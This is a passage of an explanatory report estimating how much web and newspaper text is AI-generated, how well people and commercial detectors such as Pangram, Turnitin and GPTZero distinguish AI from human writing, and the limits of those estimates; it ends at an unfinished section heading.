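Both false positive rates in this example are realistic. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of the pages in Pew's snapshots from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues used the same detector, with a threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate on a standard collection of human texts. It flagged 4.5% of real English pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages with both English and another language. The false positives tended to come from the same sites, which suggests that something in a site's template triggers the detector. Pew used a different threshold and extracted the text differently, which probably explains its lower rate.

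Graphite also tested its detectors. They flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles published before ChatGPT as AI-written, and on average missed at most 2% of 6,000 articles that Graphite had three recent models write. Correcting for error rates this low hardly changes the estimate of 50%. Some of the apparent false positives may be correct, because Graphite took the older articles from a snapshot made in March 2026, and a publisher could have had an LLM rewrite a 2021 article before then. A cleaner test needs copies archived before LLMs were in common use.

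### How Visokay and colleagues reached 24%

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2019 and August 2026. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which 58% of the archived pages had.

They used the 30 snapshots from before January 2022 to estimate false positive rates, since almost any flag on a page that old must be a mistake. The rates varied with language, length, type of domain and how well connected the site was, so they made separate estimates for different kinds of page. As a check, they ran Pangram's newest commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged, which supports treating Open Pangram's flags as errors.

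Sensitivity is harder to estimate because nobody knows which recent pages contain AI text. Visokay and colleagues tested the detectors on collections of texts whose origin is known. For Open Pangram, they left out one collection because Pangram had trained the detector on very similar texts. Including it would have raised the detector's measured sensitivity to fully AI-generated English text from 73% to 90% and made the final estimate about a fifth too low. In other languages, its sensitivity was only 36%, and the test texts came from 2023 models.

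English pages also went through a second detector, Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is. The two detectors make unrelated mistakes on human text. Of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, both flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Agreement between them should therefore be strong evidence of AI text, but Binoculars flags only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flags. Binoculars also turned out to be barely better than chance on web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram.

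Visokay and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that estimates the error rates and the share of AI text together, and weighted the results to match the make-up of each snapshot. The estimated share of AI text for August 2026 is 23.6% (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%).

The real uncertainty is much larger than that. The flags alone can't show whether a rise in flagged pages after 2022 came from more AI text or from more false positives, which could happen if, for example, people started to write more like LLMs. The model assumes that the error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. When the researchers let the rates drift gradually, in a trial on part of the data, the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. When they allowed no change, it was 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse. They say that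 the estimated level depends on what the model assumes about error rates.

For English pages alone, Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8%, more than three times Pew's 10%, although both used Open Pangram on Common Crawl snapshots taken a month apart. Part of the gap arises because Visokay and colleagues leave out pages with little text. If 58% of English pages have enough text and all the others count as human, the 32.8% becomes 19%. They calculate that Open Pangram would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages if they counted every page. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but the whole range is above 10%, so some of the gap is still unexplained. Different thresholds may be responsible.

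### Language, domain and links

Comparisons between kinds of page are more trustworthy than estimates of the overall amount of AI text, because an error that affects every page equally would not change the ranking. Pew and Visokay et al. both find far more AI text on commercial domains than on university and government domains.

| Domain | Pew, flagged, first half of 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, corrected, August 2026 |
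|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Pew's figure for .gov is based on only 669 pages, and the detector flagged about five of them. Visokay and colleagues checked whether the gap between .com and .gov only reflects other differences between the sites, such as .com pages more often being in English. When they adjusted the figures so that every domain type had the same mix of languages, lengths and link positions, the .com figure fell to 26.4% and the .gov figure rose to 7.5%.

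AI text was about twice as common on English-only pages as on pages with no English (17.0%), and pages that mix English with another language were in between (20.2%). The 17.0% is the least reliable of these numbers because it relies on a single detector that misses most AI text in other languages. It varied between 13% and 18% under different assumptions about the detectors. In every version of the model, AI text was still more common on English-only pages than on pages with no English, and the gap had grown from less than one percentage point in February 2023 to almost 16.

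Visokay and colleagues measured how central a site is using PageRank, a score that is higher if many important sites link to it. In the most central group, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least central group, which contains 90% of all domains. The least central sites mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. The two least central groups account for 79% of the increase in AI text since December 2021.

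### Faster growth and a plateau

Visokay and colleagues find that the growth of AI text is speeding up. The share of pages that contain it rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Graphite, by contrast, finds that the AI share of new articles has leveled off. It reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% after two years, but has stayed near 50% since early 2025. It was 50.9% in the last quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026, a difference well within sampling error.

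Both can be right, because one covers all existing pages and the other only new ones. Suppose new pages replace a fifth of the web each year, and the AI share of new pages roughly follows the path Graphite found. The turnover rate is invented, but the pattern does not depend on its exact value.

| Year after ChatGPT's launch | AI share of new pages | AI share of all pages at the end of the year | Increase in points |
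|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 3.6% | 3.6 |
| Second | 42% | 11.3% | 7.7 |
| Third | 50% | 19.0% | 7.7 |
| Fourth | 50% | 25.2% | 6.2 |

In the third year, for example, four-fifths of the web is still 11.3% AI text and the new fifth is 50%, so the total is 0.8 × 11.3% + 0.2 × 50%, or 19.0%. The AI share of all pages rises by an average of 5.6 points a year in the first two years and 7.0 in the next two, even though the share among new pages stops changing after the second year. The total can't exceed 50% unless the share among new pages does.

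This is probably not the whole explanation. Graphite's sample includes only English articles, so AI text may still be spreading among new home pages and product descriptions. Publishers can also have an LLM rewrite old pages, which raises the total without adding a new page. And if false positives have been rising, some of the acceleration isn't real. The next two years should help settle the question, because at its recent pace of 10.8 points a year, the share for English-only pages would pass 50% in early 2028, which could not happen if half of all new English pages were still human-written.

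Graphite suspects that growth stopped because publishers found that AI articles do badly in search results. The company sells advice on getting search traffic, so it knows the subject well but also has a commercial interest in it.

### Sites that are mostly AI text

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classifies whole sites, because a single flagged page might belong to a site whose owner usually writes by hand. It takes 15 pages from each site, removes menus and other repeated text, and scores the pages with Binoculars. A simple classifier then uses the spread of the 15 scores to decide whether the site's text is mostly AI-generated. Mistakes on individual pages tend to cancel out, and the system wrongly flagged only 0.12% of sites from 2014.

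Of 117,069 sites from Common Crawl, 7.3% were mostly AI text. The share was 2.0% among sites first archived in the second half of 2022 and rose to 25.0% for the first half of 2025. It then dipped and was 20.9% for the first half of 2026.

The dip probably results from a failure of detection. In September 2026, He and Govindan generated 67 sites with a new version of the website builder Wix, and their system missed every one. It also missed all the test sites they made with several of the newest models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector still worked on a sample of the Wix pages, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000. He and Govindan treat their figures as lower bounds because their system misses such sites. Newer models may also be why Binoculars contributed so little to the estimate of 24%.

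Sites that existed before ChatGPT have also changed. He and Govindan looked at 34,172 sites with dated pages from before and after its launch. On 14% of them, the later pages had clearly more machine-like scores, compared with about 1% when the researchers shuffled the dates at random. Readers may therefore have less reason to trust a site because they recognize its name. For example, one employee benefits site kept the same author's name and topics, but its later posts were shorter and more formulaic.

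### Newspapers, Wikipedia and social platforms

NewsGuard's list of content farms leaves out ordinary newspapers that use LLMs for some of their articles. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. AI use was more common at small local papers, in certain ownership groups, and on topics such as weather and technology.

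Emi and Spero, who developed Pangram, co-wrote the study. Tests of Pangram differ on how often it wrongly flags human writing. In Graphite's test, it wrongly flagged 1.8% of older articles. At that rate, nearly one in five flagged newspaper articles would be human-written, and the true share would be a little over 7%. Visokay and colleagues tried a newer version on old web pages and found almost no such mistakes, which would leave the share at about 9%.

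AI-generated text also appears in the large national papers, mainly on their opinion pages. Russell and colleagues also checked 45,000 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and found them 6.4 times as likely to contain AI-generated text as news articles in the same papers. Many of the flagged pieces carried the names of prominent public figures. Newspaper staff write most of the news, but outsiders write many of the opinion pieces, so editors have less control over how those are written.

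The evidence for Wikipedia is older and predates most of the growth in AI-written text on the wider web. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two detectors on new English articles, with thresholds set to flag only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. This kind of count gives a lower bound. Visokay and colleagues' figure of 11.6% for the most central sites can't be used as an estimate for Wikipedia, because that group includes software companies, publishers and governments as well as Wikimedia.

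Social platforms are the largest gap in these estimates. Common Crawl cannot reach pages behind a login, and most posts are too short for a detector to judge (Open Pangram needs at least 50 words). Earlier studies that He and Govindan review found that AI text increased sharply on Medium and Quora, where people write longer posts and answers, but slowly on Reddit. This comparison is uncertain because detectors produce many false positives on social media text. There is therefore no good estimate of AI text on social platforms, where the fake comments and propaganda accounts that cause the most concern appear.

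### Deception and readership

None of these studies measures how much of the text deceives anyone. He and Govindan found that many of the sites in their sample belong to plumbers, clinics and similar businesses. A customer who reads an LLM's description of a heating repair service is unlikely to care who wrote it if the prices and opening hours are right. But He and Govindan also found 18 sites that shared an advertising account and had more than 290,000 posts in total, on recipes, homes and similar subjects. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

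The newspaper study comes closest to measuring deception because it looked at whether AI use was disclosed. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that 96.5% of the authors and 94% of the newspapers had not disclosed any use of AI. Whether that misleads readers depends on what they expect. They may already assume that an assistant drafted a senator's column, but they probably don't assume that a chatbot wrote a reporter's account of a council meeting.

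The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In the same study, flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as others to contain made-up claims. Dolezal and colleagues had 50 people check factual claims from their sample of new websites, and found no significant link between a month's share of AI text and its share of false claims. But the test compared only 33 monthly averages, so a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.34 to count as significant, and the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Three-quarters of the American adults the researchers surveyed believed they were seeing more false information online as AI text spread.

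Readership is just as uncertain, because these estimates count a page that nobody opens as much as the front page of a newspaper. PageRank approximates how often a person clicking links at random would land on a site. Weighting sites by it lowers the AI share from 24% to between 16% and 21%, according to a rough calculation from Visokay and colleagues' figures. But people don't click at random, and many arrive from a search engine or a recommendation feed.

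AI text makes up a smaller share of search results than of new articles. In a second Graphite study, reported by Axios, AI had generated 14% of the articles that ranked in Google Search, and these tended to rank lower than human-written ones. He and Govindan found a similar share on Bing, where 13.6% of the sites in the results for 10,000 how-to questions were mostly AI text. However, they found almost no ranking penalty for these sites, and at least one appeared in the top 20 results for nearly two-thirds of the questions. Someone who often looks up instructions online has therefore probably come across these sites, but neither study recorded which results people opened.

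## Whether human readers can tell

A lecturer marking essays or a customer reading a plumber's website usually has only the text to go on. In most experiments, people who try to pick out AI-generated text do only slightly better than guessing, and people with no particular reason to look for it rarely report it. Some people who regularly use LLMs for their own writing are far better at detecting it, but researchers have tested these people only when they were told to expect AI text and had time to read closely.

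### Fake students in real exams

In the summer of 2023, psychologists at the University of Reading submitted answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4 to their own department's exams without the markers' knowledge (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*). They created accounts for 33 fake students and submitted 63 scripts in five undergraduate modules, alongside 1,134 from real students. Students took the exams at home, writing four short answers in three of the modules and a 1,500-word essay in the other two. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a one-sentence instruction and submitted its answers almost unedited.

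Markers flagged four of the 63 scripts for any kind of poor practice, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. The other 94% were not flagged. With so few scripts, the true share flagged could be anywhere from about 3% to 15% through chance alone. The markers had reason to be alert, because ChatGPT was in the news every day and the department had warned them about answers that seemed too good to be true or cited work that didn't support the claim. Some may have noticed more than they reported, since a script counts as missed if the marker suspected it but didn't say so. The study also can't show how often markers suspect honest students, because nobody knows how many of the 1,134 real students used ChatGPT too.

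The AI scripts scored just over five percentage points higher than the real ones, or a little more than half a degree classification. To see how consistent this was, Scarfe and colleagues repeatedly drew a random sample of real scripts from each module, equal in number to its AI scripts, and compared the median grades. The AI scripts had the higher median in nearly every draw in four modules but in only 19% of draws in the fifth, which gives the study's overall figure of 83.4%. The fifth module was the only one for final-year students, and the researchers suggest that GPT-4 struggled with more abstract reasoning. But that module had only three AI scripts, and a weakness of GPT-4 in 2023 is weak evidence about the models students use now.

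### Teachers who know that some essays are fake

The Reading markers were grading, whereas Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Do teachers spot AI?*, asked teachers directly which essays an AI had written. In their first experiment, 89 trainee teachers in Germany read two essays by school pupils and two by ChatGPT, knowing that half were AI-generated. They correctly identified 45% of the ChatGPT essays and 54% of the pupils' essays, which is about the same as chance.

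The second experiment used 200 experienced teachers, mostly from Britain and North America, who knew only that some of the essays were AI-generated. ChatGPT had written one essay at the level of a weak pupil and one at the level of a good pupil.

| Essay | Share of teachers who thought AI wrote it |
|---|---|
| Weak, by a pupil | 17% |
| Weak, by ChatGPT | 11% |
| Good, by a pupil | 37% |
| Good, by ChatGPT | 64.5% |

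The teachers had some idea of how ChatGPT usually writes, and did better than chance on the good essays. But they assumed that pupils had written the weak ones, so a pupil who asked ChatGPT for mediocre work would rarely have been caught. In more than a third of their judgements on good pupils' essays, the teachers wrongly said that ChatGPT had written them.

Overall, these teachers were right 55% of the time, while their average confidence was about 80%. They were no more confident when right than when wrong. The exact percentages depend heavily on the two ChatGPT essays, which Fleckenstein and colleagues used in both experiments. The teachers also didn't know the pupils, and a teacher who has read a pupil's work all year can compare a new essay with it.

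University teachers did somewhat better in *DEDICAITE*, a randomised study in which 295 of them each judged one academic text by a student or by GPT-4. About 65% were right. Half received detailed instructions on linguistic clues, which made almost no difference overall. Outside the humanities, 75% of those with instructions were right, compared with 59% of those without. Training may therefore help some people, but a difference in one subgroup needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

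### Studies from 2025 and 2026

These experiments used models from 2023, so their exact figures are out of date, but more recent studies mostly give similar results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. In the studies of essays, application statements and academic manuscripts, people were right 58% of the time on average. Ramos concludes that people in general are not reliably better than chance.

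That is a little too pessimistic, because Ramos calculated each study's margin of error from the number of readers and ignored how many texts each reader judged. Two readers of applications to a physical therapy course identified the AI-generated statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet by this method their result is not clearly better than guessing. Recent studies also don't always test recent models. For example, a 2026 study in which 20 surgeons judged full-length manuscripts, and were right 54% of the time, used ChatGPT-4.

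Medical teachers did better than average with shorter, more personal writing. In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, 28 of them correctly judged an average of 2.7 out of 4 reflections, compared with the 2 expected from guessing.

*AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder* reports a small test in which three raters each compared 18 pairs of therapy plans, with one plan in each pair written by an expert and the other by GPT-5. They correctly identified the AI-generated plan in only 17 of 54 attempts. One rater was right about only one pair. Someone guessing would do that badly about once in 14,000 tries, so this rater could evidently tell the two kinds of plan apart almost every time, but mistook the expert plans for the AI-generated ones.

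Text from newer models may still be recognisable, even if people look for the wrong signs. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 attributed 971 of 973 texts to the right AI company, which it could hardly have done if the texts carried no trace of their origin.

### Letters to legislators and propaganda

People in public life can respond to a text without asking who wrote it. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested this on American state legislators in 2020, as they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3 on these letters and had it write new ones. They then emailed about 7,200 legislators a total of 32,398 letters, some by the students and some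 by GPT-3, and compared the reply rates.

Legislators replied to GPT-3's letters only about two percentage points less often than to human-written ones. Reply rates were practically the same on gun control and health. On education, GPT-3's letters got slightly more replies, though that difference could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rate was about four points lower.

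Legislators' offices gave GPT-3's letters almost as much attention as the students' letters, which is what a lobbyist would want. But a reply doesn't prove that anyone believed a person had written the letter, since an office may answer anything that seems to come from a voter. At least one legislator became suspicious of a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father. Newer models are less likely to make that kind of mistake.

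Letters written individually by an LLM also lack the copied wording that revealed the manipulation of a 2017 consultation on net neutrality, in which only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique.

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* also found GPT-3 nearly as persuasive as human propagandists. In the experiment, 8,221 Americans read articles from real Russian and Iranian campaigns or GPT-3's articles on the same topics. After reading GPT-3's version, 44% of readers agreed with a claim, compared with 47% after reading the original. GPT-3 had received only a sentence or two of each original, plus three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate. Two of its 18 articles failed to make the intended point, and without them the gap was small enough to be chance.

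Agreement rose to 53%, higher than for the original propaganda, when the researchers used better prompts and counted only the most persuasive of three articles on each topic. Some of that lead is probably luck, because they picked those articles using the same survey answers that they used to score them. A propagandist would have to choose before seeing how readers reacted.

That experiment measured persuasion, and an article can persuade even readers who know that a machine wrote it. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a later British study, tested whether 2,340 people could recognise machine-written material such as false voting dates and invented scandals about members of parliament. Almost every model released since 2022 passed as human more than half the time, and two of the 13 models did so more often than human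 writers. Telling readers that a machine wrote a message may not make it less persuasive, according to *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025).

### People who write with LLMs

The best results by human readers come from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They took 150 articles of under 1,000 words from American publications such as *National Geographic* and had LLMs write 150 more with the same headlines and similar lengths. Freelancers labelled each article as human or AI and wrote a paragraph explaining why.

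On the first 60 articles, four people who rarely or never used LLMs for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-generated. Five people who often used LLMs for work such as editing and copywriting flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones. The same five then judged four more sets of 60. One set included paraphrased AI articles, and another included articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, which was instructed to avoid the clues the five had listed. Across all 300 articles, by majority vote, they missed one AI article and flagged no human ones.

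Individually, the readers were less accurate, averaging about 91%. One treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, which worked until the reader was given articles by o1-pro, which contained both. That reader caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones. Another reader wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one set.

Voting corrects many such mistakes. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least three are right is

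0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.99

The five readers' mistakes were probably not very strongly correlated, because the readers looked for different things. One noticed that the models kept naming people Emily or Sarah, names that appeared in about two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another focused on whether quotations sounded like real speech.

Vocabulary was the most common clue, appearing in 53% of the explanations. The experienced readers knew which words models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the inexperienced group suspected any fancy word. Sentence structure came up in 36% of explanations, such as repeated lists of exactly three items. About a quarter mentioned grammar, which was often too perfect in AI text, and nearly as many mentioned a lack of originality.

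Russell and colleagues selected their first expert for a near-perfect score, then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. All four did well, which supports the idea that experience matters, but five people are too few to show that frequent users in general are this good. The clues these readers rely on will also go out of date. Someone who learned to recognise GPT-4o by its vocabulary may do no better with a 2026 model than the rater who got the GPT-5 plans backwards.

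### Why the results differ

Experience reading LLM text helps people recognize it more than other kinds of experience do. Teachers learn how students write from years of marking, but ChatGPT had been out for less than a year when Fleckenstein and colleagues ran their experiments, and many teachers had probably read little of its output.

Length should help too, because a longer text contains more clues. The articles in the propaganda experiment had only about 150 to 300 words, and the short answers at Reading were under 200 words each. But the Reading markers flagged none of the 17 AI essays, compared with four of the 46 AI scripts made up of short answers. These numbers are too small to show that length made detection harder, but they suggest that it doesn't help much if the reader is focused on something else.

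The freelancers had a single task and spent about four to eight minutes on each article, judging by their pay of $2 an article, which came to between $15 and $30 an hour. In the same time, a marker also has to assess the argument, and a legislator's assistant may spend far less time on an email.

Readers also do better when they are looking for AI text. In one study that Ramos reviewed, people who knew their conversation partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know. The study had only 21 participants, but its result is consistent with the Zurich experiment on Reddit, where no user voiced suspicion of the AI comments over four months.

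People can fail to identify an AI even when they are trying to. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), people questioned a human and an AI at the same time and decided which was which. When the AI had a suitable prompt, they did no better than chance, even in conversations that, according to UC San Diego, lasted up to 15 minutes. Most of these experiments differ in several ways at once, so they can't show how much each condition affects people's ability to tell.

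### Why a correct suspicion is not proof

A reader's suspicion, like a detector's flag, has a predictive value. This table applies the error rates from three of the experiments to a set of essays, 10% of which are LLM-written.

| Readers | AI texts flagged | Human texts wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged text is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced school teachers | 38% | 27% | 13% |
| University teachers in *DEDICAITE* | 58% | 28% | 19% |
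| Frequent LLM users, judging alone | 87% | 5.6% | 63% |

An essay picked at random in this example has a 10% chance of being AI-generated, and a school teacher's suspicion barely changes that. Even a frequent LLM user would be wrong about more than a third of the essays they flagged. A panel of five would do much better. The panel wrongly flagged none of 150 human articles, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as 2%, and at that rate about 15% of the people it accused in this example would be innocent. It would also be expensive. Russell and colleagues spent $865 on each reader, or roughly $14 per article for all five.

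Some suspicions are correct, but a teacher can't tell which ones by how certain they feel. If the teacher gives reasons, the student can answer the accusation more easily, but the reasons can still be wrong. The freelancers gave detailed reasons for their mistakes too, and 31% of their explanations for wrongly flagging a human article mentioned vocabulary, typically because the human author had used a word like "crucial".

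Some of the Reading markers tried to confirm their suspicions by putting the exam question into ChatGPT and comparing its answer with the student's, or by running the script through a detector. A resemblance to ChatGPT's answer is weak evidence, because a good student and a model will both cover the main points of a standard question. A detector may react to the same features of style that worried the marker, so its agreement may add little. Glessmer (2026) recommends a list by Bassett and colleagues of the ways teachers try to validate a detector's results and why each is flawed.

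An invented reference is better evidence, but it doesn't establish who wrote the sentences around it, whether in an essay or a scholarly paper. Even a teacher who was certain that an LLM produced the wording would have to show that the course's rules prohibited using one.

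## Controlled tests of detection software

The best detectors now distinguish LLM-written text from human-written text far more accurately than most human readers do. In one large 2025 test, the leading detector flagged none of 1,992 human passages as LLM-written. But detectors are still much worse at judging text written by a person and an LLM together, and many tests exclude such text.

### How a test works

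To test a detector, researchers collect texts known to be written by people, usually from before ChatGPT's launch, and have LLMs write others on the same subjects and of about the same length. They run the detector on both sets, choose a threshold and count the mistakes. The result depends on the texts, the LLMs and the threshold as well as on the detector.

Detection accuracy depends on the length of the text as well as the threshold, because each word is only weak evidence. If every word gave independent evidence, the random noise in the average would fall with the square root of the number of words, so a 400-word text would have half the noise of a 100-word one. Genre also matters, because people write some kinds of text predictably. University of Kentucky's *AI Detectors* lists boilerplate, descriptions of methods and definitions of well-established concepts as having a higher risk of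 false positives. Classifiers also tend to do worse on languages and models missing from their training data.

Companies tend to advertise a single accuracy figure. Trinity College's *AI Detection Tools* lists claimed accuracies of 98% for Turnitin and 99% for Originality.ai and GPTZero. But accuracy can vary from test to test. Among the outside tests that Originality.ai lists in *AI Studies*, its detector scored 97% in two but 85% on RAID, a shared benchmark for comparing detectors. Even the same text can get very different scores when it is run through a detector again, according to research by Malik and Amjad cited in Bowdoin College's *The Case Against AI Detectors*.

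Even a careful test can't show how accurate a detector is on a university's own students' work, because nobody has a reliable record of which real essays were AI-generated. The University of Oxford's *The question of AI detection* quotes Bassett and colleagues making this objection.

### The tests of 2023

In one of the broadest early tests, Weber-Wulff and colleagues ran 14 detectors, including Turnitin's, on human writing, machine translations of human writing, ChatGPT text, and reworded ChatGPT text. They concluded that the detectors were inaccurate and unreliable, and tended to classify text as human-written. Rewording made the detectors perform much worse. Some smaller tests that the researchers reviewed also found low sensitivity. In one, which used only ten AI passages and five human ones, the detectors recognised 28% of the AI passages on average.

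In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. At least one flagged 89 of the 91, so a teacher who kept trying detectors until one flagged an essay could have accused almost anyone in this group.

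Liang and colleagues blamed the detectors' reliance on predictability. People who write in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes each next word easier for a model to guess. To test this, the researchers had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, and the share flagged fell to 11.8%. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because the detectors flagged the essays less often even after an LLM had reworded them. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. That is weaker evidence, because some of those flags may have correctly detected ChatGPT's wording.

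The 61% figure, which commentators still cite in 2026, is weak evidence about current detectors. Most of the seven detectors tested used GPT-2 to measure predictability. The two sets of essays also differed in more than the writers' first language. One consisted of formal exam answers from a Chinese educational forum, while the other came from an American competition on automated essay scoring. Liang and colleagues called their samples relatively small and asked for tests of newer detectors. American government research agencies were among the funders, and the researchers declared no conflicts of interest.

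### Fixing the false positive rate first

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, University of Chicago researchers Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero, three newer commercial detectors. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. They then had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a matching set.

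The detectors score texts on different scales, so 0.5 from one does not mean the same as 0.5 from another. To compare them at their best, Jabarian and Imas chose, for each detector and genre, the threshold that maximised

sensitivity − false positive rate

In this table, the first figure in each pair is the share of human texts wrongly flagged, and the second is the share of AI texts missed, averaged over the four models.

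| Genre | Average words (human texts) | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% / 0.4% | 1.7% / 1.0% | 2.4% / 3.3% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% / 0.8% | 2.2% / 3.3% | 1.0% / 4.0% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0% / 0.4% | 0% / 0.7% | 0.5% / 2.4% |
| News articles | 460 | 0.1% / 0.2% | 0.3% / 0.4% | 1.0% / 0.8% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
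| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0% / 0% | 0.3% / 0.2% | 0.5% / 1.0% |

These are best-case figures, because the researchers set the thresholds using the same passages they used to count errors. Pangram's threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels, and a university would need a large collection of texts of known origin to tune a detector this way. With a threshold of 0.5 for every genre, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of the human passages, but it missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, compared with 3% of those by Gemini.

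Maximising the difference between the two rates has another drawback. It treats one percentage point of false accusations as no worse than one point of missed AI texts, and few universities would agree. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose a "policy cap". An institution first decides what false positive rate it can tolerate. For each detector, it then finds the lowest threshold that keeps the false positive rate on known human texts within the cap, and compares how much LLM text the detectors still miss. These are the shares they missed, from the easiest of the four models to the hardest:

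| Highest false positive rate allowed | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% |

GPTZero missed 100% of the LLM-generated passages when its false positive rate had to stay below 0.5%. It gives very extreme scores, and about 0.7% of the human passages seem to have received the highest one, so the only way to meet that limit was to flag nothing. GPTZero would work quite well for an institution that can accept a false positive rate of 1%.

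Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01% on the false positive rate, but their sample was too small to check it, since a single mistake among 1,992 passages is already 0.05%. Even Pangram, which had no false positives at a threshold of 0.5, could have a true false positive rate of up to about 0.15%.

The results may not apply to coursework, because half of the human passages came from old novels, none were student essays, and Turnitin was not among the detectors. Two University of Chicago centres and a Google research programme supported Jabarian's work. Google makes Gemini, one of the four models, but the researchers declared no conflicts of interest.

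### A less favourable test

Hadra, Cambridge and Mesbah (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy and reliability of AI content detectors in academic contexts*, got much worse results. They ran Turnitin and Originality.ai on 192 texts, which included work by students of English as a foreign language, professional writers and LLMs, as well as hybrids of human and AI writing. They classified each text as human, hybrid or AI using the percentage of AI content each detector reported. The classifications were right 69% of the time with Originality.ai and 61% with Turnitin.

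Much of the gap between the two studies comes from the hybrids, which Jabarian and Imas left out. Originality.ai correctly labelled 2% of them, and Turnitin 31%. Using three labels also makes the test harder. If Turnitin rates an entirely AI-written essay as 85% AI and the essay is therefore labelled "hybrid", that counts as a mistake, although a teacher would notice the score.

A rough calculation suggests that this happened often. Hadra and colleagues report both the overall accuracy and the average of the success rates for the three labels, which was 60% for Originality.ai and 51% for Turnitin. If there were 48 texts of each of the four kinds, the two measures together imply that Originality.ai correctly labelled about 96% of the human texts and 82% of the AI texts, and Turnitin about 92% and 30%. Most of Turnitin's mistakes would then be on AI texts and hybrids. But it would also have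 labelled about eight of the 96 human texts as at least partly AI, well above the rate of under 1% that the company advertises.

Both studies can be right, because a detector can separate purely human from purely AI text very well and still fail to measure how much of a mixed text came from an LLM. The type of writing also matters. Arab World Books' *The False Positive Epidemic* reports that both detectors were 28 to 38 percentage points less accurate on science texts than on humanities texts, and the Chicago test included no science writing.

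Both detectors did worse on longer texts, the opposite of what Jabarian and Imas found. One possible reason is that a longer text contains more passages for a detector to misjudge, and a few errors are enough for it to label a human or AI text as a hybrid.

### Non-native writers since 2023

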